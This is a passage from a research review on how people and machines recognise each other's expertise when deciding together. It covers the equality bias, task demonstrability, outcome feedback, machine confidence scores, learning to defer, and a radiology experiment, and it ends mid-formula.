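People also infer competence from a person's background and characteristics, which sociologists call status cues. Specific cues, such as experience of the task, relate to a particular ability, while people associate diffuse cues, such as gender or general education, with competence at almost anything. *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups* (Bunderson, 2003) examined both kinds in self-managed production teams at a large high-technology company. Specific cues better predicted whom members thought expert in teams that had been together longer and shared authority more widely, while diffuse cues did better in newer teams and those with centralised authority. Teams also performed better when members with the relevant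 specific cues had more influence. Because this was a field study, good performance may itself have helped teams discover whose experience counted.

Better cues, such as a colleague's past forecasts, often exist if somebody makes the effort to look for them. Barton and Bunderson (2014), in *Assessing member expertise in groups*, treat careful assessment as a question of motivation. Members must care about the outcome, believe they can find out who is expert, and believe that knowing would help. If any of these is missing, they will probably fall back on first impressions. A junior auditor who expects the partner's opinion to prevail anyway has little reason to check the partner's record.

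### Equal weight for unequal partners

Even when group members have good information about each other's ability, it may barely change their joint decision. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, paired people on a visual task and found an "equality bias": members gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, no matter how much they differed in competence.

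The participants were 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, who worked in pairs for 256 trials. In each trial, a faint target appeared in one of two short intervals, and each man privately reported which one and how confident he felt. When the two disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that the better members were right about 70% of the time and the weaker ones about 30%. These figures must refer to disagreements, since guessing would be right half the time. Better members still adopted their partner's answer in more than 40% of cases, while weaker members adopted their better partner's answer in only about half.

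If the better member is right in 70% of disagreements but cannot tell which ones are the exceptions, he should never give way, and the pair will be right in 70% of disagreements. Giving way 30% of the time, which Medical Xpress calls the logical choice, lowers that figure to 58% if he does it at random. At the rates the pairs showed, random deference would make them right in only about 52%. The real pairs probably did better than this, because they had some information about how sure each man was.

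Mahmoodi and colleagues tried three ways to remove the bias towards equal weighting, and it persisted each time. They showed participants how well each of them was doing, secretly made the task harder for the weaker member, and paid for correct joint decisions. Participants who were shown the gap in competence still weighted the two opinions almost equally. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can recognise the better judge and still fail to use that knowledge.

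Some of the proposed explanations are social. According to Medical Xpress, people may not want sole responsibility for a decision, weaker members may want to feel relevant, and stronger members may not want to exclude them. People may also want to avoid conflict. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them against one another.

In experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better member but very unequal pairs did not, as the formula for equal weighting predicts. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* offers an explanation based on how partners communicate rather than on politeness. People seem to have communicated the strength of their evidence and its precision as a single ratio, which their partners heard as confidence. A man who says he is "fairly sure" may have sharp eyes and have seen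 something faint, or have poor eyes and have seen something that looked vivid, and his partner cannot tell which.

If this is right, a different channel of communication should help, and *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that the disadvantage of having a weak partner disappeared when pairs expressed confidence through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied. Partners of similar ability still gained from working together this way, but less than they gained from talking freely. A fixed scale is therefore better for unequal pairs and conversation is better for equal ones, though a pair may not yet know whether its members are equally able.

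Medical Xpress describes the equality bias as apparently universal among people. It appeared in three countries, so it isn't specific to Denmark, but it can disappear depending on how a pair works together. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, had pairs search a display for the odd item out. In one condition, members first decided privately and discussed only their disagreements. In the other, they negotiated a joint answer from the start. When the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display, pairs that had decided privately gave the weaker partner too much credit. In pairs that negotiated from the start, the more reliable partner dominated, as they should, and the joint decisions improved.

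Perhaps a private decision gives each member a position to defend and makes an even split seem fair. Someone who has seen almost nothing and has not yet committed to an answer can let the other person lead. But negotiating immediately gives up the independence that makes a second opinion valuable, and Hertz and colleagues accept that social influence may harm a group that would otherwise combine its opinions well.

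### Demonstrability

A group hardly needs to know who its expert is if members can check an answer for themselves. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, use the term "task demonstrability" for the criteria a group must meet to choose a correct answer whenever any member prefers it. Laughlin and Ellis set out four such criteria in 1986. Members must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those without the answer must know enough to recognise it when they hear it, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

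Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the example of the 14-member commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of material from the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets and put it in ice water. It stayed compressed for a time, so it could not have sealed a joint in the cold. The other members could see this for themselves, so they did not need to decide whether Feynman was an authority on rubber.

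Psychologists call the rule "truth wins" if one correct member is enough to bring the group round. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs a second member who also has the right answer. If each of n members has an independent chance p of solving a problem alone, the group's chances under the two rules are

$$P_{\text{truth wins}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

$$P_{\text{truth-supported wins}} = 1-(1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

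If each member independently has a 40% chance of solving a problem, a group of three has a 78% chance when one correct member is enough and a 35% chance when two are needed. Laughlin found that groups come close to the first rule on mathematical problems and closer to the second on verbal problems such as analogies. For a pair, the chances are 64% and 16%. The 16% is well below either member's chance alone, because a pair has no third person to support whoever is right. A pair working on a problem without a demonstrable answer therefore depends heavily on knowing which member to believe.

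Group size mattered even on a task where correct answers are easy to demonstrate. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) describes an experiment in which people worked out which number each of ten letters stood for. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, and Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately.

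Demonstrability also depends on the audience. A proof that convinces mathematicians may leave everyone else having to trust its author. Bonner and colleagues think the original concept fits poorly with lasting teams whose members differ in expertise and whose tasks have many parts, so they restated the four criteria and built a questionnaire to measure them. According to Niccum, about 200 people rated how well each of 42 statements fitted the criteria. Their ratings reduced the list to 12 statements, which another group of about 200 used to rate a team project of their own. The questionnaire should help a team find out whether it lacks information or goodwill. However, it records members' impressions, so a team that confidently agreed on a wrong answer might rate itself highly.

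If answers were perfectly demonstrable, a person would always take correct advice and never take incorrect advice (H = 1 and F = 0 in the formula for a pair's accuracy). The screener and the aid would then reach their full potential, even if the screener did not know which of them was better overall.

### Predictions for a person and a machine

These findings come from groups of people. If they also apply to a pair with one machine member, researchers should observe the following:

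1. People who have no record of a machine's results judge its expertise by surface cues, such as fluent wording, a confident tone or a famous manufacturer. Changing these cues while keeping accuracy constant changes how far people follow the machine, and it does so most among new users.
2. Outcome feedback helps people to rank themselves and the machine correctly, and it works faster when the gap between them is wide. For the screener who is right about 69% of bags and the aid that is right about 93%, ten bags are enough to put the aid ahead with a probability of 88%. With a gap of ten points, most people will need far more cases.
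3. People who correctly say that the machine is the better judge still give it too little weight. If the equality bias comes from a wish to spare a partner's feelings, it should be weaker with a machine than with an equally accurate person. If it comes from the way people express and interpret confidence, replacing the human partner will not be enough to remove it.
4. An answer that the person can check raises H and lowers F. An explanation that merely sounds convincing raises both, because the person accepts more good advice and more bad advice.
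5. When a person and a conversational system work out an answer together from the start, the better judge has more influence than when the person decides privately first. This has to hold in both directions. If the system dominates even when the person is the better judge, the result that Hertz and colleagues found in human pairs does not carry over.

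## Recognising expertise between a person and a machine

A person who works with a machine may know which of them is right more often (overall recognition) or which is right about a particular case (case-by-case recognition). An invented set of 100 cases shows how much this difference matters.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58 | 12 |
| Person wrong | 22 | 8 |

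The person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the machine on 80. Someone who knows only which member is more accurate overall, and acts on it, will follow the machine every time and score 80, which is the most that overall recognition alone can produce. Someone with perfect case-by-case recognition would know which member to follow on each case and score 92, because both members are wrong on only 8 cases.

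Real people fall somewhere in between. Suppose Anna overrules the machine on 9 of the 12 cases where that helps and on 4 of the 22 where it hurts. She and the machine score 80 + 9 − 4 = 85, which is synergy. Ben also overrules it on 9 of the 12, but on 11 of the 22, so he and the machine score 78. Ben has some case-by-case recognition, since he overrules the machine on 75% of the cases where that helps and 50% of those where it hurts. But the first rate is only 1.5 times the second, and it would have to be more than 22/12, or about 1.8, times the second for the pair to beat the machine alone.

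The radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' knee MRI data resembled Ben. When they disagreed with the machine, they kept their own answer 91% of the time if the machine was wrong and 84% of the time if it was right, but they still lost accuracy by overruling it. Campagner and colleagues attribute case-by-case recognition of expertise to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and want researchers to measure it alongside accuracy.

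People can also achieve synergy by learning which kinds of cases the machine handles well. Suppose half of the 100 cases are ordinary and half are unusual. The machine is right on 48 ordinary cases and 32 unusual ones, while the person is right on 30 ordinary cases and 40 unusual ones. If the person follows the machine on ordinary cases and their own judgement on unusual ones, they will be right on 88, even if they cannot tell who is right in any particular case.

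### Learning what a machine is good at

In *You Complete Me*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) tested whether people can learn this. Participants identified shapes with the help of an AI assistant. In some conditions the assistant had the same expertise as the participant, and in others it filled some or all of the gaps in the participant's expertise. On each trial participants guessed the shape's category, saw the assistant's guess and made a final decision. They then learned whether their decision and the assistant's guess were right.

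Participants could tell whether the assistant was an expert. They relied on it more as its expertise became more complementary, and their performance improved. Their trust did not always follow the same pattern, so a trust questionnaire may be a poor measure of whether someone has recognised a machine's expertise.

The conditions made learning easier because participants got immediate feedback on both members of the team after every shape. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and may not know which features of a scan make the machine unreliable.

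### Trust in a face recognition system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated face recognition system. The researchers told participants that the system was right 95% of the time, and excluded anyone who got this figure wrong in a later check. But apart from three examples, participants never learned the right answers.

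Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, which was augmentation but still short of the system's 95%. The system was wrong on two of each person's 40 pairs. The averages imply that participants corrected about 1.1 of these two errors and overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct decisions, so they overruled the system about 56% of the time when it was wrong and 7% of the time when it was right. They were therefore about eight times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a correct one, which shows considerable case-by-case recognition. But the system made 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so participants still introduced more errors than they fixed.

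The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. The 25 who believed they were better than the system achieved a median of 22% of their possible improvement, compared with 60% for the rest, although the two groups had done about equally well alone. In an earlier experiment that Carragher and colleagues reanalysed, people who preferred a computer's help to a person's also gained more. But they stated this preference after the task, so doing well with the system may have caused it.

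Trust also made people worse at catching the system's mistakes. Working alone, both groups correctly judged an average of about 1.55 of the two hardest pairs, which the system would have got wrong. When people saw the system's wrong answers, the average fell to 1.06 in the trusting group and 1.33 in the other. Trust seems to have made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, which helped overall because most of the advice was right.

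Overconfidence, a common explanation for ignoring a better machine, fits these results badly. After the first 40 pairs, participants guessed on average that they had got 64% right, but the actual figure was 82%. Their confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.09), so those who most needed help were no more likely to know it. On average they predicted that they would be right 81.5% of the time with the system, and 127 of the 160 predicted a score below 95%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that participants may have known they would disregard correct decisions. Some may not have believed the instructions, since participants' average estimate of the system's accuracy was 88%.

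Fifteen people got every assisted pair right. If everyone had corrected the system's errors and overturned its correct decisions at the average rates, about three people would have had perfect scores by chance, so some people probably are better than others at working with the system. But 40 pairs with two system errors give only weak evidence of who they are. The three people who had perfect scores when working alone all made mistakes with the system's help.

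### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

Many researchers have supposed that people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this on 80 students who played quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. Half then worked with an aid that had a d′ of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time, and half with one that had a d′ of 1.05 and was right 70% of the time. Everyone trained with outcome feedback, but only half of each group kept receiving it during the test.

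| | Aid alone (d′) | Pair without feedback (d′) | Pair with feedback (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weaker aid | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.5, their trust in the better aid at 3.4 and their trust in the weaker aid at 2.5. Those with the weaker aid followed it to some extent, although comparing their trust with their confidence should have led them to ignore it. Confidence did not predict how students used the aid, but trust correlated modestly (0.31) with accepting its all-clears.

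Feedback seems to have improved the students' use of the better aid without changing their stated trust in it. By the contingent criterion formula, a person with a d′ of 1.8 should shift the criterion by about 1.2 after each verdict from an aid that is right 90% of the time. Students without feedback shifted it by 0.7 on average, and those with feedback by about 1.15, yet the two groups' trust ratings were almost the same, at 3.3 and 3.4. Mahmoodi and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing human pairs the gap in their competence did not remove the equality bias.

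Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored the weaker aid. That conclusion is too strong if the aid's errors were unrelated to how the bars looked, because a weak but independent aid could then have raised the pair's d′ to about 2.0. The best shift would have been about 0.5, close to the students' average. Fatigue may partly explain their poor results, since the 200 assisted trials came last and the experiment had no group that continued without an aid.

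Wiczorek and Meyer doubt that overconfidence was the main problem. They suggest that people treat the job as teamwork, and so feel they should both contribute something themselves and use what the aid contributes. They compare this with a study of human advisers in which even experts accepted about 20% of the advice novices gave them. The explanation fits both halves of the experiment, but they did not test it.

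### Seventy-four studies, ten with feedback

Most research on people and AI gives participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found no synergy on average. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 test trials and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

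Berger and colleagues then asked whether studies with feedback showed more synergy. They measured synergy with Hedges' g, which here is the pair's performance minus that of its better member, in standard deviations, so a negative g means the pair did worse. The 74 studies contributed 370 results.

| Conditions | Results | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
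| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(The last two rows are subsets of the first two.) The clearest finding is that pairs did worse than their better member when people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero and it comes from only 24 results. The estimated difference between these two groups is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback made a difference in conditions without explanations.

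They interpret this as evidence that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible. People can learn from what an explanation shows, such as the features the AI relied on, but they need the right answers to find out which explanations accompany mistakes. Without those answers, a persuasive explanation may only make people more likely to accept the AI's advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* reports that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. In that situation, accepting the AI's advice more often would help, whatever the reason for accepting it.

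However, the evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose simpler tasks, or tasks where people's skills and the AI's are better matched. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding each of the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 models. This makes several rival explanations less likely, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Wiczorek and Meyer did assign feedback at random, and their result fits only partly, because feedback helped pairs with the better aid a good deal but did not produce synergy.

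The analysis may also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies report an average over all trials, including those before anyone had learned much. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. Feedback that is late, noisy or unrelated to anything people can see in a case is unlikely to help.

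### Feedback that people have to pay for

People often learn how good a machine is only by consulting it. Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*, set up this situation with 30 teams of four people. Each team answered 45 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and science, and could consult one of four AI agents on each question. The agents were right between 60% and 90% of the time, but the teams knew only that each was right at least half the time. Teams earned 4 points for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer and lost 1 for consulting an agent. Members first answered privately and then discussed the question by text chat. They saw the correct answer after each question, and after every five questions they rated one another's influence and the agents' accuracy.

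Teams consulted an agent on about 26% of the 45 questions, which is fewer than 12 consultations, or about three per agent if a team spread them evenly. After three questions each, an agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of having more correct answers than one that is right 60% of the time. Team members could learn about one another on every question, but they had very little evidence for choosing between agents.

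*Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) reviews these experiments and concludes that people were too averse to risk and explored the agents too little. Their caution was partly justified, because consulting an agent raised the expected payoff on a question only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. A fairly sure team therefore had good reason not to ask, but it missed information that could have helped with later questions.

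When teams did ask the agent, they relied heavily on its answer. In the model that best predicted their final answers, the agent's answer had a weight of 0.9 and the members' earlier answers had a weight of 0.1. Ye and colleagues attribute this to teams asking only when they were unsure. In the face-matching study, by contrast, the system's answer appeared on every trial, whether or not anyone wanted it.

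Teams also misjudged their human members. Askarisichani and colleagues report that more accurate members gained more influence, but so did more confident ones. Less accurate members were worse at recognising the experts and tended to rate everyone about the same. If the same is true with machines, less accurate people, who have the most to gain from a good aid, may be among the slowest to notice that it is good.

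### Confidence that tracks correctness

A machine can make case-by-case recognition easier by reporting how sure it is. This works only if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration does not guarantee this. A machine that is right on 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a person spot its mistakes.

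Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure a machine's metacognitive sensitivity by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

They also work out how much a person could gain from it. Suppose a person is right with probability p on every case and a machine is right with probability a. After a suitable transformation, the machine's confidence follows one normal curve when it is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong, with the averages s standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(s/√2). The ideal person follows the machine whenever its confidence is high enough that its answer is more likely to be right than their own. The pair's accuracy is

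$$a\,[1-\Phi(r)] + p\,[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+s)]$$

where

$$r = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p\,(1-a)}{(1-p)\,a} - \frac{s}{2}$$

Φ(r) is the share of the machine's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + s) is the share of its wrong answers that fall below it. The first term covers the cases where the person follows the machine and is right, and the second covers the cases where the person uses their own answer instead and is right.

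Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots in four colours and picked the most common colour. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer and confidence of one of five AI assistants, and could then change their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. The last column of the table applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time, the average for participants working alone.

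| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the four equally accurate assistants, people did better as the assistant's confidence became more informative, and synergy grew from about one point to 12. In the last row, an assistant that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than one that was right 66% of the time but had less informative confidence. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. It can't happen when the person is guessing, because the best policy is then to follow the assistant every time, so only its accuracy matters.

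People used the confidence scores well in Li and Steyvers' study, while Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not benefit from similar numbers. One likely reason is that the aid in those earlier experiments was 93% reliable, much better than the people it helped, so even good use of the numbers could raise accuracy by only a few points. Li and Steyvers' assistants were weak enough for people to contribute a lot. The confidence scores of their best assistants were also unusually informative, with an AUC of 0.99, which means they distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

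Recognising who is right can be much harder with real systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on tasks that included reading long documents, checking facts and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and majority votes of people were right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfectly recognising which to trust on each question would have given 77.8% accuracy. The best automatic rule for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

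Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and chance could explain the smaller gain. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. The participants were not specialists, and experts might catch more of the model's errors.

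The model's mistakes followed some patterns that people could learn. In one deception task, people were better at spotting social manipulation and the model was better at spotting technical threats. Knowing this would help someone decide when to trust the model, even if its confidence scores were useless.

### Confident wording

Language models express confidence in prose as well as in numbers, and people are used to reading a colleague's tone as a sign of knowledge. The second study in *You Complete Me* tested the effect of wording. The assistant now explained its recommendations, sometimes in "embracing" language that endorsed the recommendation and sometimes in "distancing" language that held back from endorsing it. Embracing language increased people's agreement with the assistant, and distancing language reduced it.

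An assistant's wording can help people judge its advice if it sounds sure when it is likely to be right and hesitant when it isn't, because its tone then works like an informative confidence score. Li and Steyvers cite a 2025 study in which people were better at identifying a language model's correct answers when its explanations conveyed its confidence well. If the assistant sounds sure about everything, its tone can only raise or lower acceptance of all its advice, whether right or wrong.

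Language models may be especially misleading in this respect. A person who knows little about a subject often hesitates, gets the terms wrong or runs out of things to say. A language model can produce a fluent, well-organised paragraph whether or not its content is accurate, so some of the usual signs of ignorance are missing. The experiment on shapes makes this worry reasonable, but it did not compare a fluent model with a hesitant one that was equally accurate.

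Models also differ a good deal in how informative their internal confidence is. Li and Steyvers analysed 102 variants of open language models from 2023 and 2024 and found that more accurate models usually had more informative confidence, with some clear exceptions. A developer who picks a model by accuracy alone may therefore miss one that would help people more.

### Machines that estimate a person's skill

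Recognition can also run the other way, with the machine estimating how good the person is. The simplest method is to keep a score. One of Ye and colleagues' models starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely and updates after each answer. After k correct answers out of n, its estimate is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who gets 7 out of 10 right therefore has an estimated accuracy of 67%, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between about 39% and 89%. Software keeps a more accurate record than a busy colleague would, and can keep a separate one for each kind of case. But it needs feedback on outcomes as much as a person does, and splitting the record leaves fewer cases of each kind to learn from.

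A machine could also use indirect signs of expertise. Askarisichani and colleagues describe a neural network that used the content and timing of team members' chat messages, along with their correct answers, to predict how much influence each member had. They hope that software could one day monitor how a group learns who knows what, and step in to help. But confident members gained influence as well as accurate ones, so a machine that treated influence as a measure of skill would copy the group's mistakes about its members.

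Even with a good estimate of the person's skill, designers must decide how the machine should use it. One approach is to build a machine that is strongest where the person is weak. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna) points out that this often makes the machine worse where the person is strong. The person may then lose trust in it and ignore its advice when they most need it. A machine that mostly agrees with the person keeps their trust, but may reinforce their errors.

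Amin, Yin and Khanna propose an adaptive ensemble, a combination of models that can align with the person in some cases and complement them in others. This might keep people paying attention to the machine's advice. But agreement on cases the person already understands is weak evidence of how good the machine is on the rest, so the trust people gain from that agreement could be misplaced.

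## Coordination: who decides, in what order and with what knowledge

Recognising the better judge improves a decision only if that judge's answer can affect it. This depends on coordination, meaning how the members' work is arranged.

Coordination is different from trust and from communication, which is the passing of information between members. At an airport where every alarm sends the bag to a secondary search, the screener and the aid are tightly coordinated, although they barely communicate and the screener's trust in the aid makes no difference. A doctor may discuss a diagnosis with a chatbot for ten minutes and trust it a good deal, but they have very little coordination if the hospital has never settled whether she should form her own opinion first or what she should do if they disagree.

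*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on people working with autonomous agents. Most of this research is about how teams assign roles, coordinate, delegate and build a shared understanding of the task, and much less is about how teams form or improve over the long run. Yet few experiments on decision making have divided the work between person and machine. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did so, according to Big Medium's commentary on it, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

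### Four arrangements for the same 100 cases

The invented set of 100 cases, half ordinary and half unusual, shows how much the arrangement can matter. The person is right on 70 of the cases and the machine on 80.

| | Ordinary | Unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| Only the person right | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Only the machine right | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 7 | 8 |

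If nobody departs from a shared answer, the arrangement affects only the 34 cases on which one member is right and the other wrong. Using the machine's answer every time scores 80. Let x be the number of the 12 cases on which the person's (correct) answer counts, and y the number of the 22 on which the person's (incorrect) answer counts. The pair then scores

$$80 + x - y$$

The next table applies this to four arrangements. The numbers for divided cases follow from the table above. The other numbers are guesses about how a person or a machine might behave.

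| Arrangement | x (of 12) | y (of 22) | Pair right | Cases the person judges | Who has to recognise expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 6 | 4 | 82 | 100 | The person, on each case |
| Own judgment first | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 | The person, on each case |
| Cases divided in advance | 11 | 3 | 88 | 50 | Whoever draws the dividing line |
| Machine passes on cases | 10 | 5 | 85 | 30 | The machine, on each case |

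When advice comes first, the person sees the machine's answer together with the case. This is fast, but the person may never form the judgment that would have contradicted that answer.

When the person has to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, the two judgments stay independent, and the workplace has a record of both. This takes longer, because the person has to judge every case in full and then reconsider some of them. People may also defend an answer once they have given it. Hertz and colleagues found something like this in human pairs, which gave the weaker partner too much credit when the members had first decided privately. In the table, committing first keeps four more of the person's correct answers, but also six more of the incorrect ones.

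If the cases are divided in advance, the person doesn't have to judge the machine. In past results, the machine did better on ordinary cases and the person on unusual ones, so the machine decides the 50 ordinary cases and the person decides the other 50. The drawback is that neither checks the other's decisions. The division also has to be based on something visible before anyone has judged the case, and it can become outdated when the software changes. If one case in ten goes to the wrong side, the score drops from 88 to about 85.

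In the last arrangement, the machine assesses every case and passes some to the person. If it passes on the 30 it is least sure about, this saves the most work, but the person never sees the machine's confident mistakes. This way of choosing cases also doesn't account for how good the person is on those 30. A machine that did account for this might pass on a different 30, with the same 10 cases that only the person gets right but just one that only the machine gets right. The pair would then score 89.

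### Learning to defer

Choosing those cases well is the purpose of learning to defer, a way of training a machine to decide which cases to keep and which to pass to a person. Simpler systems pass on a case whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel objected that this takes no account of the person, who may be just as bad at the same cases. Their method works as follows:

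1. Collect past cases with known answers, along with what the person said about each one.
2. Give the machine two outputs for each case, an answer of its own and a choice between keeping the case and passing it on.
3. When the machine keeps a case, charge it for its own error. When it passes a case on, charge it for the person's error, plus a small fee for the person's time.
4. Adjust both outputs together until the total charge is as low as possible.

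Write s = 1 if the machine passes the case on and s = 0 if it keeps it, and let t be the fee. If every error costs 1, the charge for a case is

$$(1-s)\,[\text{machine wrong}] + s\,\big([\text{person wrong}] + t\big)$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The lowest expected charge comes from passing on a case whenever

$$P(\text{person right}) - t > P(\text{machine right})$$

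with both probabilities estimated for cases like this one. Take a machine that is 70% sure of its answer, and ignore the fee. If the case is unusual, it should go to the person, who is right on 80% of unusual cases. If it is ordinary, the machine should keep it, because the person is right on only 60% of those. A fixed confidence level would treat the two cases alike.

Training both outputs together can also change what the model becomes good at. A model too simple to do well on every kind of case can become more accurate on ordinary cases at the expense of unusual ones, which the person will handle. Tested alone, it might look worse than a model trained in the normal way.

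One obstacle is that training works by small adjustments, while the machine must either keep a case or pass it to the person. Madras and colleagues dealt with this by having the machine learn a probability of passing. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), instead treated "pass to the person" as one more possible answer. For a scan that may show cancer, the machine scores three options: cancer, no cancer and pass. For each case, training raises the score of the correct diagnosis, and also the score of passing if the person got that case right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, choosing the highest score leads to the best policy.

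The method needs a person's answers to many cases, which few workplaces record, and it estimates how good that person was when they gave those answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, add that research of this kind ignores how people respond to the way cases are divided between them and the machine. If a machine has already cleared the bags that are almost certainly harmless, a sensible screener will expect bombs to be more common among the rest and judge those bags differently. The screener's record on an ordinary mix of bags is then a poor guide to how well they will judge the remaining ones.

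### How radiologists weigh a machine's prediction

The best evidence for dividing cases comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

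The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Radiologists' average performance did not change with the AI because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. They did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when their own assessment was uncertain, and worse when they had been confident, without the AI, that the patient did not have the condition. Someone who combined the information correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it.

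Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how people revise a probability. Let q be the radiologist's estimate without the AI and p the estimate with it. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log R + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

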